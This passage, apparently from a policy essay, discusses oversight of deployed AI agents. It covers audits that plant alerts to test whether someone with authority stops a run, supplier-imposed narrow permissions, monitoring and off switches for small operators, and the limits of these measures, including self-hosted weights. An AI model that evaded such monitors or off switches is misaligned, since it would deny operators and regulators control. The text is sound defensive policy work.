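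An annual audit would probably miss a problem that develops over six weeks, but it could test whether warnings reach the right people. An auditor might plant a realistic alert on a weekend, time how long it takes to get to someone with the authority to stop the run, and see whether that person stops it.

### Operators without a security team

A ten-person company that runs a few agents cannot keep security staff on call day and night, and regulators could not inspect every one of these companies. But many small operators rely on the same model developers, hosting companies and marketplaces. A law could require those suppliers to sell agents with narrow permissions by default, monitor them for severe misbehaviour and give each customer an off switch that works. The law would set a minimum standard for thousands of operators while regulating far fewer companies.

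Having suppliers monitor their customers' agents would give the suppliers more power over customers and more access to their data, and a faulty monitor could stop all those agents at once. Operators who run downloaded weights on their own machines would not be covered. For them, the most practical checks may be at the services their agents need, such as banks and cloud providers, which can refuse an agent that has no identifiable operator.
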